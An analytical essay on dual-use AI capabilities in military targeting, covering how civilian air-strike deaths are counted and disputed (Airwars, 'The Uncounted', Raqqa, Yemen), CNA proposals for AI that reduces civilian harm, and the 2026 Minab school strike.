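# Capabilities that both prevent harm and enable it: how to weigh them in decisions about AI

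## What it means for one capability to prevent harm and cause it

A *dual-use capability* reduces harm and increases the power to harm through the same property. One example is software that tells military vehicles from farm trucks. An air force can use it to avoid striking the trucks, and also to search thousands of hours of drone video for military vehicles across a whole road network, far faster than analysts could by eye.

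A mistake in April 1999 shows why it matters to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. During its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO bombed vehicles on the roads around Djakovica, in Kosovo, over about an hour and a half. The pilots believed they were attacking the forces that had been burning villages nearby, but there were tractors and civilians on the road. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reported in 2000 that the pilots had viewed the target with the naked eye from 15,000 feet. By NATO's account, the vehicles looked military from that height, but the cockpit video showed what looked like tractors. Software that analyzed the video as it came in might have given the pilots reason to hold their fire.

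The same ability can be applied to a whole front, where Ukraine's unmanned systems produce more than 50,000 video streams every month. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, published in October 2026, gives the defence ministry's 2025 figures for an AI system called Avengers, which could identify about 70% of the enemy equipment in such video and detect an object in 2.2 seconds. The 70% figure doesn't measure how often the system mistakes a farm truck for enemy equipment, which is the rate the farmer's safety depends on. Vehicle hunting is already a large part of this war, with or without AI. Mukhina (2026) reported that Ukraine had wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads.

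### Two senses of "dual use"

In an older sense, *dual use* describes a product or facility with both a civilian and a military function. Schmitt's *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (2005) gives the examples of a factory that makes goods for both markets and an airfield that serves both kinds of aircraft. Governments handled this kind of dual use largely through export controls. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, describes how concern then moved from technologies to research, and cites an influential 2004 American report on biotechnology and terrorism.

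The newer sense of "dual use" contrasts good purposes with harmful ones. Miller and Selgelid (2008) write in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* that the dilemma arises because the same research can sometimes serve either purpose. Douglas (2014) gives a stricter definition in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, with three conditions: someone must be deciding whether to pursue a project likely to create or spread scientific knowledge; that knowledge must have both desirable and undesirable uses; and the risk of undesirable uses must be high enough to make it unclear whether the person may go ahead.

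The truck software fits the newer sense better than the older one, since both of its uses are military, but it doesn't fit exactly. Miller and Selgelid worry about other people misusing a scientist's well-intentioned work, whereas a dual-use capability can add to harm without misuse or a second party. An air force may fly many more missions because it can now spare farm trucks, and each mission puts some bystanders at risk.

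### Why the harmful part stays in

The software's ability to spare trucks cannot be separated from its ability to target troop carriers, because both depend on telling the two apart. If an engineer weakens that distinction until the software can no longer identify troop carriers, it can no longer rule out trucks as targets either.

A developer can restrict who has the capability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents a training method, GRAM, that steers what a model learns about a sensitive field into a separate module, which the developer can offer to some users and withhold from others. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed such capabilities as effectively as filtering the training data did, and far more effectively when only part of the data was labeled. Users without the module lose the good uses of the field along with the bad. Giving a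 capability to defenders or vetted users earlier or more fully than to others is called *differential access*. It does not change the capability itself, which can still both prevent harm and cause it.

Threat detection can also both prevent harm and enable it. A program that probes a network for weaknesses shows the owner what to repair and an intruder how to get in. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders better access to AI, uses this overlap as its example. Similarly, an analysis of communication records can expose fraud, but *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that the same kind of analysis serves political repression. For this reason, the study argues that recording only whether a chatbot complied with a surveillance request is too crude. It favors assessing whether the answer gives a potential attacker meaningful *uplift*, which is the ability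 a person gains from an AI system beyond what information and tools available elsewhere already provide.

Biological knowledge is the classic case of a capability that can be used for good or harm. Research on viruses helps health officials prepare for a pandemic, but it could also do harm through terrorism or a laboratory accident, as an essay on dual-use research in The Conversation notes. AI tools for chemistry and biology have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a tool for making molecules less toxic that researchers repurposed, with trivial modifications, to make them more toxic. A program must be able to predict toxicity in order to reduce it, and the same predictions work equally well for increasing it. According to the report, there is no easy way to restrict the harmful uses of such tools without hampering legitimate research.

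### Accuracy and target discrimination

When applied to weapons, the word *precision* covers at least two abilities. One is *accuracy*, which means landing near the aim point. Schmitt explains that the standard measure is the *circular error probable*, the radius of the circle within which half of the weapons fall. For a B-17 bomber in the Second World War, this radius was about 3,300 feet, and it took roughly 1,500 flights and 9,000 bombs to have a high probability of damaging one small target. By 2005, the radius was about 20 feet for an ordinary bomb fitted with a satellite guidance tail kit and dropped from up to 15 miles away.

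*Target discrimination* means choosing the right aim point by telling lawful targets from civilians and civilian objects. Guidance kits don't help with this. On 7 May 1999 NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. The strike killed three people and injured about 15. In Afghanistan on 29 August 2021, an American drone crew killed ten civilians with a Hellfire missile after mistaking a family's Toyota for the car of an Islamic State target. An article on guided weapons in The Conversation cites this strike to show that a missile's precision does little to protect people once the attacker has chosen the wrong car. Both are cases of *misidentification*, which means attacking civilians or civilian objects in the belief that they are lawful targets. Greater accuracy can make such an error deadlier because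 the weapon is less likely to miss.

The reverse failure also occurs. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) recounts *New York Times* reporting that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where its software selected propane tanks of a kind it had learned to recognise. The drone missed them, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these are the first such deaths on Ukraine's record. The software found the kind of object it was built to find, but that does not settle whether a petrol station's tanks were a lawful target.

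Accuracy does help reduce *collateral damage*, the incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a target the attacker believes is lawful. A weapon that lands close to its aim point can carry a smaller charge, and the attacker has less need to strike again.

### Distinction, precaution and proportionality

A Just Security article on civilian protection, by writers who have served in military operations, describes three duties that the law of armed conflict places on an attacker. *Distinction* forbids aiming at civilians or civilian objects, as well as attacks not directed at a specific military target. *Precaution* requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to give warning where circumstances permit. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete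 and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Proportionality is judged by what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, so a strike with terrible results may still have been lawful. Schmitt adds that critics often misapply the rule by looking only at the number of deaths. The test is whether the harm is excessive relative to the advantage sought, and a high death toll alone does not show that it is.

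The duties apply mainly to individual attacks, so they don't limit the total harm. The ICTY committee recommended that the prosecutor not investigate the Djakovica bombing, finding that the aircrews had not deliberately attacked civilians and had not been reckless enough to justify criminal charges. The US Air Force's inspector general likewise found that the drone crew in 2021 had not broken the law of war. The committee did say that proportionality can be judged across more than one incident. But the harm is then weighed against the goals of the campaign, and important goals can justify many deaths.

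A better capability also changes which attacks are lawful. If sensors and guidance lower the civilian harm that an attacker expects from bombing a building in a city, proportionality may permit an attack it once forbade. Schmitt pointed out in 2005 that precision opens up targets, above all urban ones, that were previously off-limits, and that because such strikes are seldom free of civilian harm, the added targets increase the potential harm to civilians. But good surveillance also constrains attackers, who find it harder to pass off a strike on civilians as an honest mistake.

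### Uses multiplied by harm per use

Simple arithmetic keeps these effects apart. *Harm per use* is the average harm to bystanders each time someone uses the capability, for example civilian deaths per strike. Then

total harm = number of uses × harm per use.

Write *N* and *h* for the two factors before a new capability arrives, and *N′* and *h′* for the factors afterwards. Total harm falls only if *N′/N* is smaller than *h/h′*. If harm per use halves, total harm falls only while the number of uses less than doubles. The break-even point moves quickly as the improvement grows:

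| Fall in harm per use | Growth in uses at which total harm is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

*Rebound* is extra use that occurs because each use has become less harmful, cheaper or faster. It is not inevitable. Schmitt notes that precision reduces repeat strikes and may shorten a campaign, which would lower *N*. Whether rebound outweighs these effects in practice has to be judged from strike records, and people dispute what those records show.

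Average harm per use can mislead if the new uses differ from the old. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, 200 in all. Better sensors reduce deaths at the same targets to 0.5 per strike, for a total of 50. The air force then makes 60 more strikes in crowded districts it used to avoid, killing three civilians each time and adding 180 deaths. Average deaths per strike have fallen from 2 to about 1.4, but total deaths have risen from 200 to 230. Multiplying the new rate at the old targets by all 160 strikes would have predicted 80 deaths.

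The identity is true by definition, but it leaves out harm to lawful targets, because harm per use covers only bystanders. A weapon that halves civilian deaths while killing ten times as many conscripts therefore counts as an improvement. Some people will accept that because soldiers are legitimate targets in war, but that is a moral judgement built into the identity.

The harm that the uses prevent is also missing. NATO said it aimed, on the day of the Djakovica bombing, to destroy forces it had seen setting fire to civilian houses. If a strike stops such an attack or ends a war sooner, more strikes may mean fewer civilian deaths overall. Counting the harm prevented requires the *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the capability, and nobody can directly observe what would have happened.

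A count of deaths per strike also misses deaths from long-term destruction, in this case because they happen later. In 1999 NATO attacked electricity grids because they supplied the Yugoslav army's command structures. Civilians depend on the same power, and the count leaves out a person who dies months later because a clinic or water pump has stopped working.

Other actors may also acquire the capability. Satellite guidance kits cost about $20,000 each in 2005, and Schmitt judged that they brought precision warfare within reach of many air forces. The drone in Zaporizhzhia ran on a consumer-grade Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the computer is not on sale in Russia but that resale markets supply it. With several users, the identity becomes a sum with a separate *N* and *h* for each, and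 later users may not share the first user's purposes. Amnesty International reported in 2016 that air attacks had hit six hospitals or medical facilities in opposition-held parts of Syria within three months. An attacker who means to hit a hospital does more harm per use with an accurate weapon than with an inaccurate one.

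## How civilian deaths from air strikes are counted

Harm per use is hard to establish in an air war because counts of civilian deaths in the same campaign often differ widely. In the Syrian city of Raqqa, for example, a Coalition led by the United States fired about 21,000 munitions between June and October 2017 while allied local fighters took the city from Islamic State (ISIS). The table compares the deaths the Coalition had admitted at three dates with the count kept by Airwars, a London organisation that collects reports of civilian casualties. The figures come from Airwars' *Death in the city* (May 2018), *Credibility Gap* (later in 2018) and *At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (2019), the last of which is on a joint study with Amnesty International.

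| Date | Deaths admitted by the Coalition | Deaths estimated by Airwars |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 25 | at least 1,400 |
| Later in 2018 | 26 | 1,498 to 2,032 |
| April 2019 | 159 | at least 1,600 |

The official count of civilian deaths rose more than sixfold in a year, long after the fighting had stopped. An early official figure therefore depends on how many allegations reviewers have assessed, as well as how many people died. Even the 2019 figure is only about a tenth of the Airwars estimate.

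### Video, local reports and visits to the site

Armed forces mostly count civilian deaths from the air. The journalist Anand Gopal said on Democracy Now! (2017) that most of the Coalition's numbers began with internal reports, for example when a crew saw a civilian vehicle appear after releasing a bomb. For allegations from outside, reviewers checked whether the logs showed a strike near that place and date, looked at any video, and classed the allegation as credible or non-credible. According to Airwars, 67% of the Coalition's admissions came from its own crews and analysts. This internal reporting is a strength of military review, because local people had not publicly reported more than half of the confirmed incidents in Iraq at the time.

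Reviewers rarely visited the strike sites. Airwars knew of only one site that Coalition investigators had visited. The New York Times later sued for the military's assessments and obtained more than 1,300 of them. A 2022 article in Responsible Statecraft describes the review process in these documents as often defective and unreliable.

Airwars researchers gather every public claim they can find about an incident, mainly in the local language and regardless of the source's politics, and then grade the incident. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), written for the war in Gaza, defines the grades.

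| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | One of the warring parties has accepted responsibility |
| Fair | Two or more sources give a reasonable account and blame a specific party |
| Weak | Nothing yet corroborates the harm or the party responsible |
| Contested | Sources or physical evidence point to different parties |
| Discounted | Later information suggests the original claim was wrong |

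Airwars gives each incident a minimum and maximum number of deaths, and the estimates for Raqqa add up the deaths from incidents graded fair or confirmed. By 2018, local sources had alleged more than 26,000 civilian deaths from Coalition actions in Iraq and Syria. Airwars judged 6,300 to 9,700 of these likely, while the Coalition had admitted 892.

A tally of this kind depends on people being able to report, and it misses deaths that nobody mentions in public. It also rises when more people start reporting, even if the number of deaths stays the same, so it can mislead about trends, including in before-and-after comparisons of American strikes in Somalia. Airwars also uses slightly different tests to grade incidents in Gaza and Raqqa. In Gaza, local sources seldom name the attacker because they consider it obvious, so Airwars grades an incident as fair if a single source names one.

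Investigators who visit the site can learn things that video and online posts don't show, such as who lived in a house. The work is slow, though, and usually has to wait until the fighting has moved on. In Raqqa, Amnesty International verified 641 victims on the ground, and with Airwars it collected the names of more than 1,000. The 641 verified victims alone were four times the number the Coalition had admitted.

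### People inside buildings

A camera above a road can show a motorcyclist riding into the blast area but not a family sheltering in a basement. Airwars examined the reasons the Coalition gave for civilian harm in 81 incidents it had admitted at Raqqa and Mosul, the Iraqi city it helped to retake in 2016–17. In 28 of them (35%), civilians had entered the target area just before or after the crew released the weapon. Only two involved civilians inside the building under attack. The true number of such cases is probably higher, since the Coalition gave no reason for 33 incidents and attributed seven to secondary explosions, which can bring down a building on the people inside. Even so, the share is surprisingly small, given that British forces aimed at buildings in 63% of their strikes at Raqqa and most of the deaths that local sources credibly reported in the two cities involved damaged or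 destroyed buildings.

An attacker may not know that there are civilians in a building it bombs. In the deadliest strike the Coalition admitted, on 17 March 2017, American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a building in western Mosul from which ISIS fighters were shooting. The building collapsed and killed at least 105 civilians. An American inquiry concluded that neither the Coalition nor the Iraqi troops nearby had known that anyone was sheltering there, and that bad weather had prevented video surveillance beforehand. It blamed the collapse on explosives that ISIS had placed inside, but local people disputed this. The building was the only site that Coalition investigators visited.

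That same month a strike hit a school at al-Mansoura, near Raqqa. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, then the Coalition's commander, told reporters, "We saw what we expected to see." A United Nations commission found that 150 civilians had died. The Coalition maintained for more than a year that no civilians had died, then admitted 40 civilian deaths after reviewing interviews and video from Human Rights Watch.

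Counts that are biased toward visible deaths can distort comparisons between weapons or tactics. If an air force moves from bombing roads to bombing apartment blocks, its official civilian deaths per strike may fall while the real figure rises. Better sensors could instead raise the recorded toll, because crews would see more of the people they hit.

### Khan and Gopal's ground sample

Gopal and another journalist, Azmat Khan, wanted to know what share of all strikes killed civilians. Investigators who visit only the places where people have complained can't calculate this share, because they never see the strikes that harmed no civilians. Gopal and Khan published their results as *The Uncounted* in The New York Times Magazine in November 2017.

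They chose three places in northern Iraq that ISIS had held: the centre of the town of Qayyarah, the small settlement of Shura, and the Aden district of East Mosul. In each, they tried to find every air strike by going street by street and checking satellite images from before and after. They left out houses that neighbours had demolished in revenge after ISIS fled. According to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the pair, they questioned hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS such as ammunition vests, and checked each allegation with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

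Of the 103 strikes in the sample, about one in five had killed civilians, 75 in all. The Coalition had acknowledged none of these deaths. By its own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157, with 466 deaths in all. The share of strikes that killed civilians was 31 times as high in the sample. The sample gives about 0.73 deaths per strike, and the official record about 0.03. Khan told PBS News Hour that in about half of the 20 incidents there was no discernible ISIS target nearby, which suggests misidentification more than bombs that missed.

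The 31-fold figure may overstate the gap, because the official rate covers all of Iraq while the sample covers three populated places, where a strike is more likely to kill someone than in open country. However, the Coalition's record for the Qayyarah district alone was no closer to the ground count. In it, Khan found about 450 strikes and two acknowledged reports of civilian deaths, one of which the Coalition later changed to an injury. The sample also includes strikes by the Iraqi air force, but Khan said the rate of one in five held for strikes identified as the Coalition's.

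A sample of 103 is also small. If it were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 28%, and even 13% is about twenty times the official rate. It was not a random sample of Iraq, so multiplying one in five by all 14,000 strikes would not give a reliable total.

Gopal thought any geographic bias had made the rate too low. A large tribe in the region had long worked with American forces, so the Coalition had better informants there than in western Iraq. The sample also leaves out West Mosul, where the destruction was worse, and every strike after December 2016, when the Obama administration let more commanders approve strikes.

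### Who counts as a civilian

People who agree on how many died in an air strike may still disagree about how many were civilians. Gopal argued on Democracy Now! that the Coalition in effect assumed the people it hit were ISIS until someone proved otherwise. *The Uncounted* describes the case of Basim Razzo. In September 2015 the Coalition bombed his home in Mosul and his brother's house next door, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The Coalition posted a video of the attack online, called the target a car-bomb factory, and counted the dead as ISIS. It accepted that they were civilians only after a long exchange with the journalists.

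Airwars starts from the opposite assumption and treats a victim as a civilian unless a source says otherwise. If sources disagree about a person's status, it counts the death only in the upper end of its range. Where the evidence is thin, as it often is for men of fighting age, the count depends largely on the starting assumption. Ground investigators face a similar difficulty. Khan and Gopal's sample probably leaves out many children of ISIS members, whose families had fled or were in detention camps at the time.

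A government can also exclude a whole category of deaths from its count without disputing any individual death. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's count for 2025 leaves out everyone who died in American air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Government officials told Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, that the year's casualty report was "sickening" and a "joke".

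### The military's reply

In September 2017, shortly after giving up command of the Coalition, Townsend answered the critics in *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*. Townsend argued that reported death tolls relied on scant information from questionable sources, that the press printed them as fact, and that such claims strengthened ISIS's hold on civilians. Townsend blamed ISIS for the danger they faced, because its fighters welded doors shut on hostages and shot people who tried to flee, and warned that pausing the strikes would only prolong the battle.

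According to the reply, the Coalition had assessed 270 Airwars allegations and judged 258 non-credible. For 119 of these, it had made no strike nearby. Another 60 were too vague about date or location to assess. The remaining 79 either lacked sufficient evidence or were still under assessment.

The group of 119 is the strongest evidence for Townsend's side, but it depends on the accuracy of the Coalition's logs. The military denied several of the 103 strikes whose coordinates Khan and Gopal submitted. Khan told PBS News Hour that for some of these, the Coalition had itself uploaded video of a strike in the same area. The 60 vague reports show a real limit of remote monitoring, but a report with no exact address can still describe a real death. Counting the last 79 cases as non-credible while they were still open makes the rejection rate look firmer than it was. Overall, the Coalition showed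 that it could confirm few of the claims, not that most were false.

A Lowy Institute commentary on the quarrel partly agreed with Townsend, warning that some groups allege civilian deaths without knowing the facts and that others promote claims they know to be untrue. Airwars grades claims and discards many for lack of support, but a false story that several outlets repeat could still pass.

Townsend's rate also depends on what counts as one use. The Coalition had carried out 24,160 strikes, which included 51,038 *engagements*, and Townsend reported that 0.32% of engagements had led to a credible report of civilian casualties. Dividing the same incidents by strikes gives about 0.7%, roughly twice Townsend's rate and close to the one in 157 that Khan and Gopal took from official data for Iraq.

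### The Yemen admissions

In an August 2026 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that American strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians, one of the largest official tolls in recent years. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that 80 of them died when American forces hit the port of Ras Isa in April 2025, during a seven-week campaign of more than 1,000 strikes against the Houthi movement. Another strike killed 68 at a detention centre, and an attack on a house in the capital, Sanaa, killed five.

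Congress has required an annual Pentagon report on civilian casualties since the defence law for 2018, and CSIS's *Operational Security, Accountability, and Civilian Casualties* notes that the Pentagon must consider credible public and non-governmental sources. Airwars had referred all three Yemen incidents to the military. Based on American intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting, the Pentagon found that the strikes had "more likely than not" harmed civilians, according to the Associated Press (2026).

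Outside counts are higher. Airwars found at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents, and the Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 deaths (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year*).

Where the Pentagon and Airwars both recognise an incident, their counts nearly agree. Airwars counted at least 84 deaths at the port, against the Pentagon's 80, and its first estimate for the house in Sanaa was three or four, against the official five. The gap between their totals comes from some 27 other incidents, mostly far smaller than the port strike, with about 70 deaths between them. The Pentagon's figure covers about two-thirds of the deaths in the Airwars count but only a tenth of the incidents. The two sources are therefore fairly close on how many people the campaign killed, but they differ tenfold on how often a strike killed a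 civilian, which is the question Khan and Gopal asked in Iraq.

### Which strikes used AI

Judging whether AI makes strikes less harmful requires knowing which strikes used it, and armed forces rarely disclose that. None of the counts described here separates strikes on targets that software proposed from strikes on targets that human analysts found. The number of uses, *N*, and the harm per use, *h*, are therefore unknown for AI-assisted strikes, even in campaigns where the total number of civilian deaths is fairly well established.

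Publishing strike records can help rule out a country's involvement in an incident. Britain released the date, approximate location and stated target of more than 1,700 of its strikes on ISIS, and officials answered queries about particular cases. This allowed them to rule out British aircraft in 90% of 111 incidents from 2016 that Airwars had flagged. Britain later gave less detail. It gave no location more precise than the city for 17.5% of its strikes in the battle of Mosul and 80% of its strikes at Raqqa.

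To test how an AI system affects civilian deaths, a log of air strikes would also have to record whether software proposed or checked the target, how many civilian deaths the attackers expected, and what investigators later found at the site. Without those entries, outsiders can only compare whole campaigns from before and after an air force adopted the system, and those campaigns also differ in terrain, enemy and rules for approving strikes.

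## How better target identification lowers the harm of each strike

Armed forces rarely disclose which strikes used AI, so the argument that AI can save civilians relies mainly on records of how past strikes went wrong. If most civilian deaths come from errors that better information would have prevented, software that supplies that information in time should lower the average harm per strike.

### Why strikes kill civilians

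The largest collection of such records belongs to CNA, an American research organisation that works closely with the US military. Its analysts started by reconstructing friendly fire incidents involving American forces. One, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, also harmed civilians because a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong place. The analysts then used the same method to study about 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, used this material to work out which errors AI might prevent.

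In Afghanistan between 2006 and 2008, international forces tried to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. Commanders had assumed the deaths were collateral damage. CNA found that about half the cases it studied were caused by misidentification, which using smaller bombs does not prevent.

Lewis and Ilachinski divide both causes further.

| Cause | Type | What goes wrong |
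|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Misperception | Civilians look or behave like a threat |
| Misidentification | Misassociation | Information about a real target becomes attached to civilians |
| Collateral damage | Expected harm | The attacker foresees the deaths and accepts them as proportionate |
| Collateral damage | Unanticipated presence | The attacker misses people who are already there or who arrive later |
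| Collateral damage | Unanticipated effects | The weapon misses, damages a neighbouring building or sets off a second explosion |

In most of the incidents, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. This is the strongest point in favour of AI, since an attacker who expects no civilian deaths may well hold fire on learning that a family is inside. A 2023 summary by CNA sorts the incidents into 12 pathways to harm and concludes that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. How often each pathway occurs is less certain than the list itself, because CNA could study only recorded incidents, and military records tend to miss people inside buildings.

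Diagnosing the errors also appears to reduce them. In 2009 a CNA-led team analysed incidents in Afghanistan while the fighting went on, and commanders changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints in response. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and continued to fall. Harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it, so fewer operations do not explain the whole improvement. CNA was assessing changes that it had helped to design, and none of them used AI. Still, the results suggest that many of the deaths were avoidable.

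### Finding a target and identifying it

A strike begins with detection, or noticing an object that might be a target. Identification then establishes what the object is. Suppose software searches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile and the rest civilian, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 hostile vehicles and 495 civilian ones (5% of 9,900), so only about one flagged vehicle in six is hostile.

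The table shows what happens as the false alarm rate falls while the detector continues to find 95 of the hostile vehicles.

| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Share of all flagged vehicles that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 90% |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% keeps 396 civilian vehicles from being wrongly flagged, without missing any more hostile ones. The gain is large because civilian vehicles are far more common. For the same reason, a detector that works well on a military convoy may perform badly on ordinary traffic. The gain also shrinks if the search expands. An air force that used the better detector on 100,000 vehicles with the same mix would flag 990 civilian vehicles, twice as many as the worse detector flagged among 10,000.

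A second check can remove many of the errors before a flagged vehicle becomes a target. If the check is also right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 90 hostile and 25 civilian vehicles will remain out of the original 590. But mistakes are often related. For example, two checks that rely on the same bad photograph will tend to fail on the same vehicle.

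The second check can be another look. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were burying a bomb. Since nothing required an immediate attack, the crew moved to a different angle and saw that they were children. Software could prompt crews to take a second look whenever certain risk factors are present.

Software might also catch misassociation, such as when a drone follows a fighter's car, loses it behind a building and picks up a similar car on the other side. If nobody notices the swap, the evidence against the fighter counts against a stranger. A program that compares the car's current appearance with earlier footage could raise an alarm. Another program could search for a red cross or red crescent, which operators may miss because they are concentrating on a threat or using an infrared camera that shows colours poorly.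 Australia's armed forces have tested this kind of search in the field with useful results. A site can lose its legal protection and fighters can misuse the symbol, so the symbol alone does not settle whether a site is protected, but an alert would make the crew check.

### Estimating who else is there

Once planners have a target, they may prepare a *collateral damage estimate*, a forecast of how many civilians the attack will kill or injure. They base it on imagery of the area and a standard statistical model of where people are likely to be. Both can be inaccurate in wartime. The imagery covers only a short period, perhaps weeks before the attack, and the model reflects ordinary life, whereas families in a war zone may be hiding together in one house.

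Lewis and Ilachinski also found that militaries did not calibrate these models against the results of real strikes. Calibration would mean grouping past strikes by how many civilian deaths planners had predicted, then comparing each group with the number investigators later found. If strikes with a forecast of zero killed an average of 0.5 civilians, planners could correct the next forecast. Khan and Gopal's ground sample in Iraq found far more deaths per strike than the official record, which suggests the correction could be large. Calibration needs ground investigations like theirs, because official counts that miss most deaths would make a poor forecast look accurate.

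There is no public sign that the US military has since begun to calibrate its estimates, and it has lost some of the people who might have done so. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing risk more closely before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

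AI could improve the estimate even without calibration. One function Lewis and Ilachinski propose would compare the images used to make the estimate with images taken just before the attack. Extra cars outside a house, for example, could mean people have moved in.

The data company Palantir sells a tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The tool always checks the military's No Strike List of civilian sites. The customer chooses the radius, the other data sources and how many times to run the check. The No Strike List can be out of date, so Palantir suggests adding phone location data, social media posts and reports from aid groups, which AI can read much faster than analysts can. These sources are weakest where people have no phone signal or are afraid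 to post. A clean result therefore means only that the chosen sources show no civilian site within the chosen radius.

### Choosing the weapon and the moment

With a good estimate of civilian harm, planners can tell when to use a smaller bomb or wait for a different weapon. Houston Cantwell, a retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about flying an F-16 over an Afghan town in 2010 when fighters ambushed an American convoy from several buildings. The rules allowed the pilots to drop 500-pound bombs. They judged that the bombs would also wreck neighbouring houses and that the enemy fire was doing little damage, so they held off. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

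One of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent American operations was people wandering into the target area. Lewis and Ilachinski call them *transient civilians*. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing, and by the time someone enters the narrow picture it may be too late to steer the weapon away. Crews in Afghanistan learned to zoom out again before deciding to fire. Software could watch the wider scene continuously and warn the crew. This might have helped in the incidents at Raqqa and Mosul in which civilians entered the target area around the time the weapon was released, but it would have done little for people already hiding indoors.

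Having more time appears to make strikes much safer. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) found that planned air strikes in Afghanistan rarely killed civilians in 2006 and 2007. Nearly all the civilian deaths it recorded from air strikes came from unplanned ones, many in support of troops under fire. The comparison exaggerates the effect of planning, because planners can choose isolated targets while troops in an ambush cannot. But CNA's analysts also found that some attacks that began in self-defence continued after the danger had passed, without the review that an ordinary attack would have required.

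AI could bring some of the care of a planned strike to an unplanned one. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said AI helps planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). A commander could use the time saved to check the target again or to find the next one.

Most of these benefits are still predictions. Lewis and Ilachinski observed in 2022 that armed forces were not choosing equipment for how well it protected civilians, and that they had bought even precision weapons to hit military targets more effectively. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for AI in targeting, reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The incident records give good reason to think AI could save civilians, but they cannot show that any army has used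 it that way.

### Outdated records at Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first wave of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound in quick succession while at least 170 pupils were there, killing at least 165 people. A United Nations mission later counted 157 deaths. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

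The missiles appear to have landed where planners intended, so greater accuracy would not have saved the children. The New York Times (2026), citing a preliminary inquiry, reported that the school had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. In the CNA analysis's terms, this was a misassociation, because the building was still linked to the base although children now used it.

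The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a *decision-support system*, which is software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets or actions to a human who decides. Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon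 Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review lists reliance on the software as one cause, alongside old intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff, which is a narrower finding than the headline suggests. The sources behind Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November. The accounts agree that the record was outdated, which could have misled a human planner just as easily.

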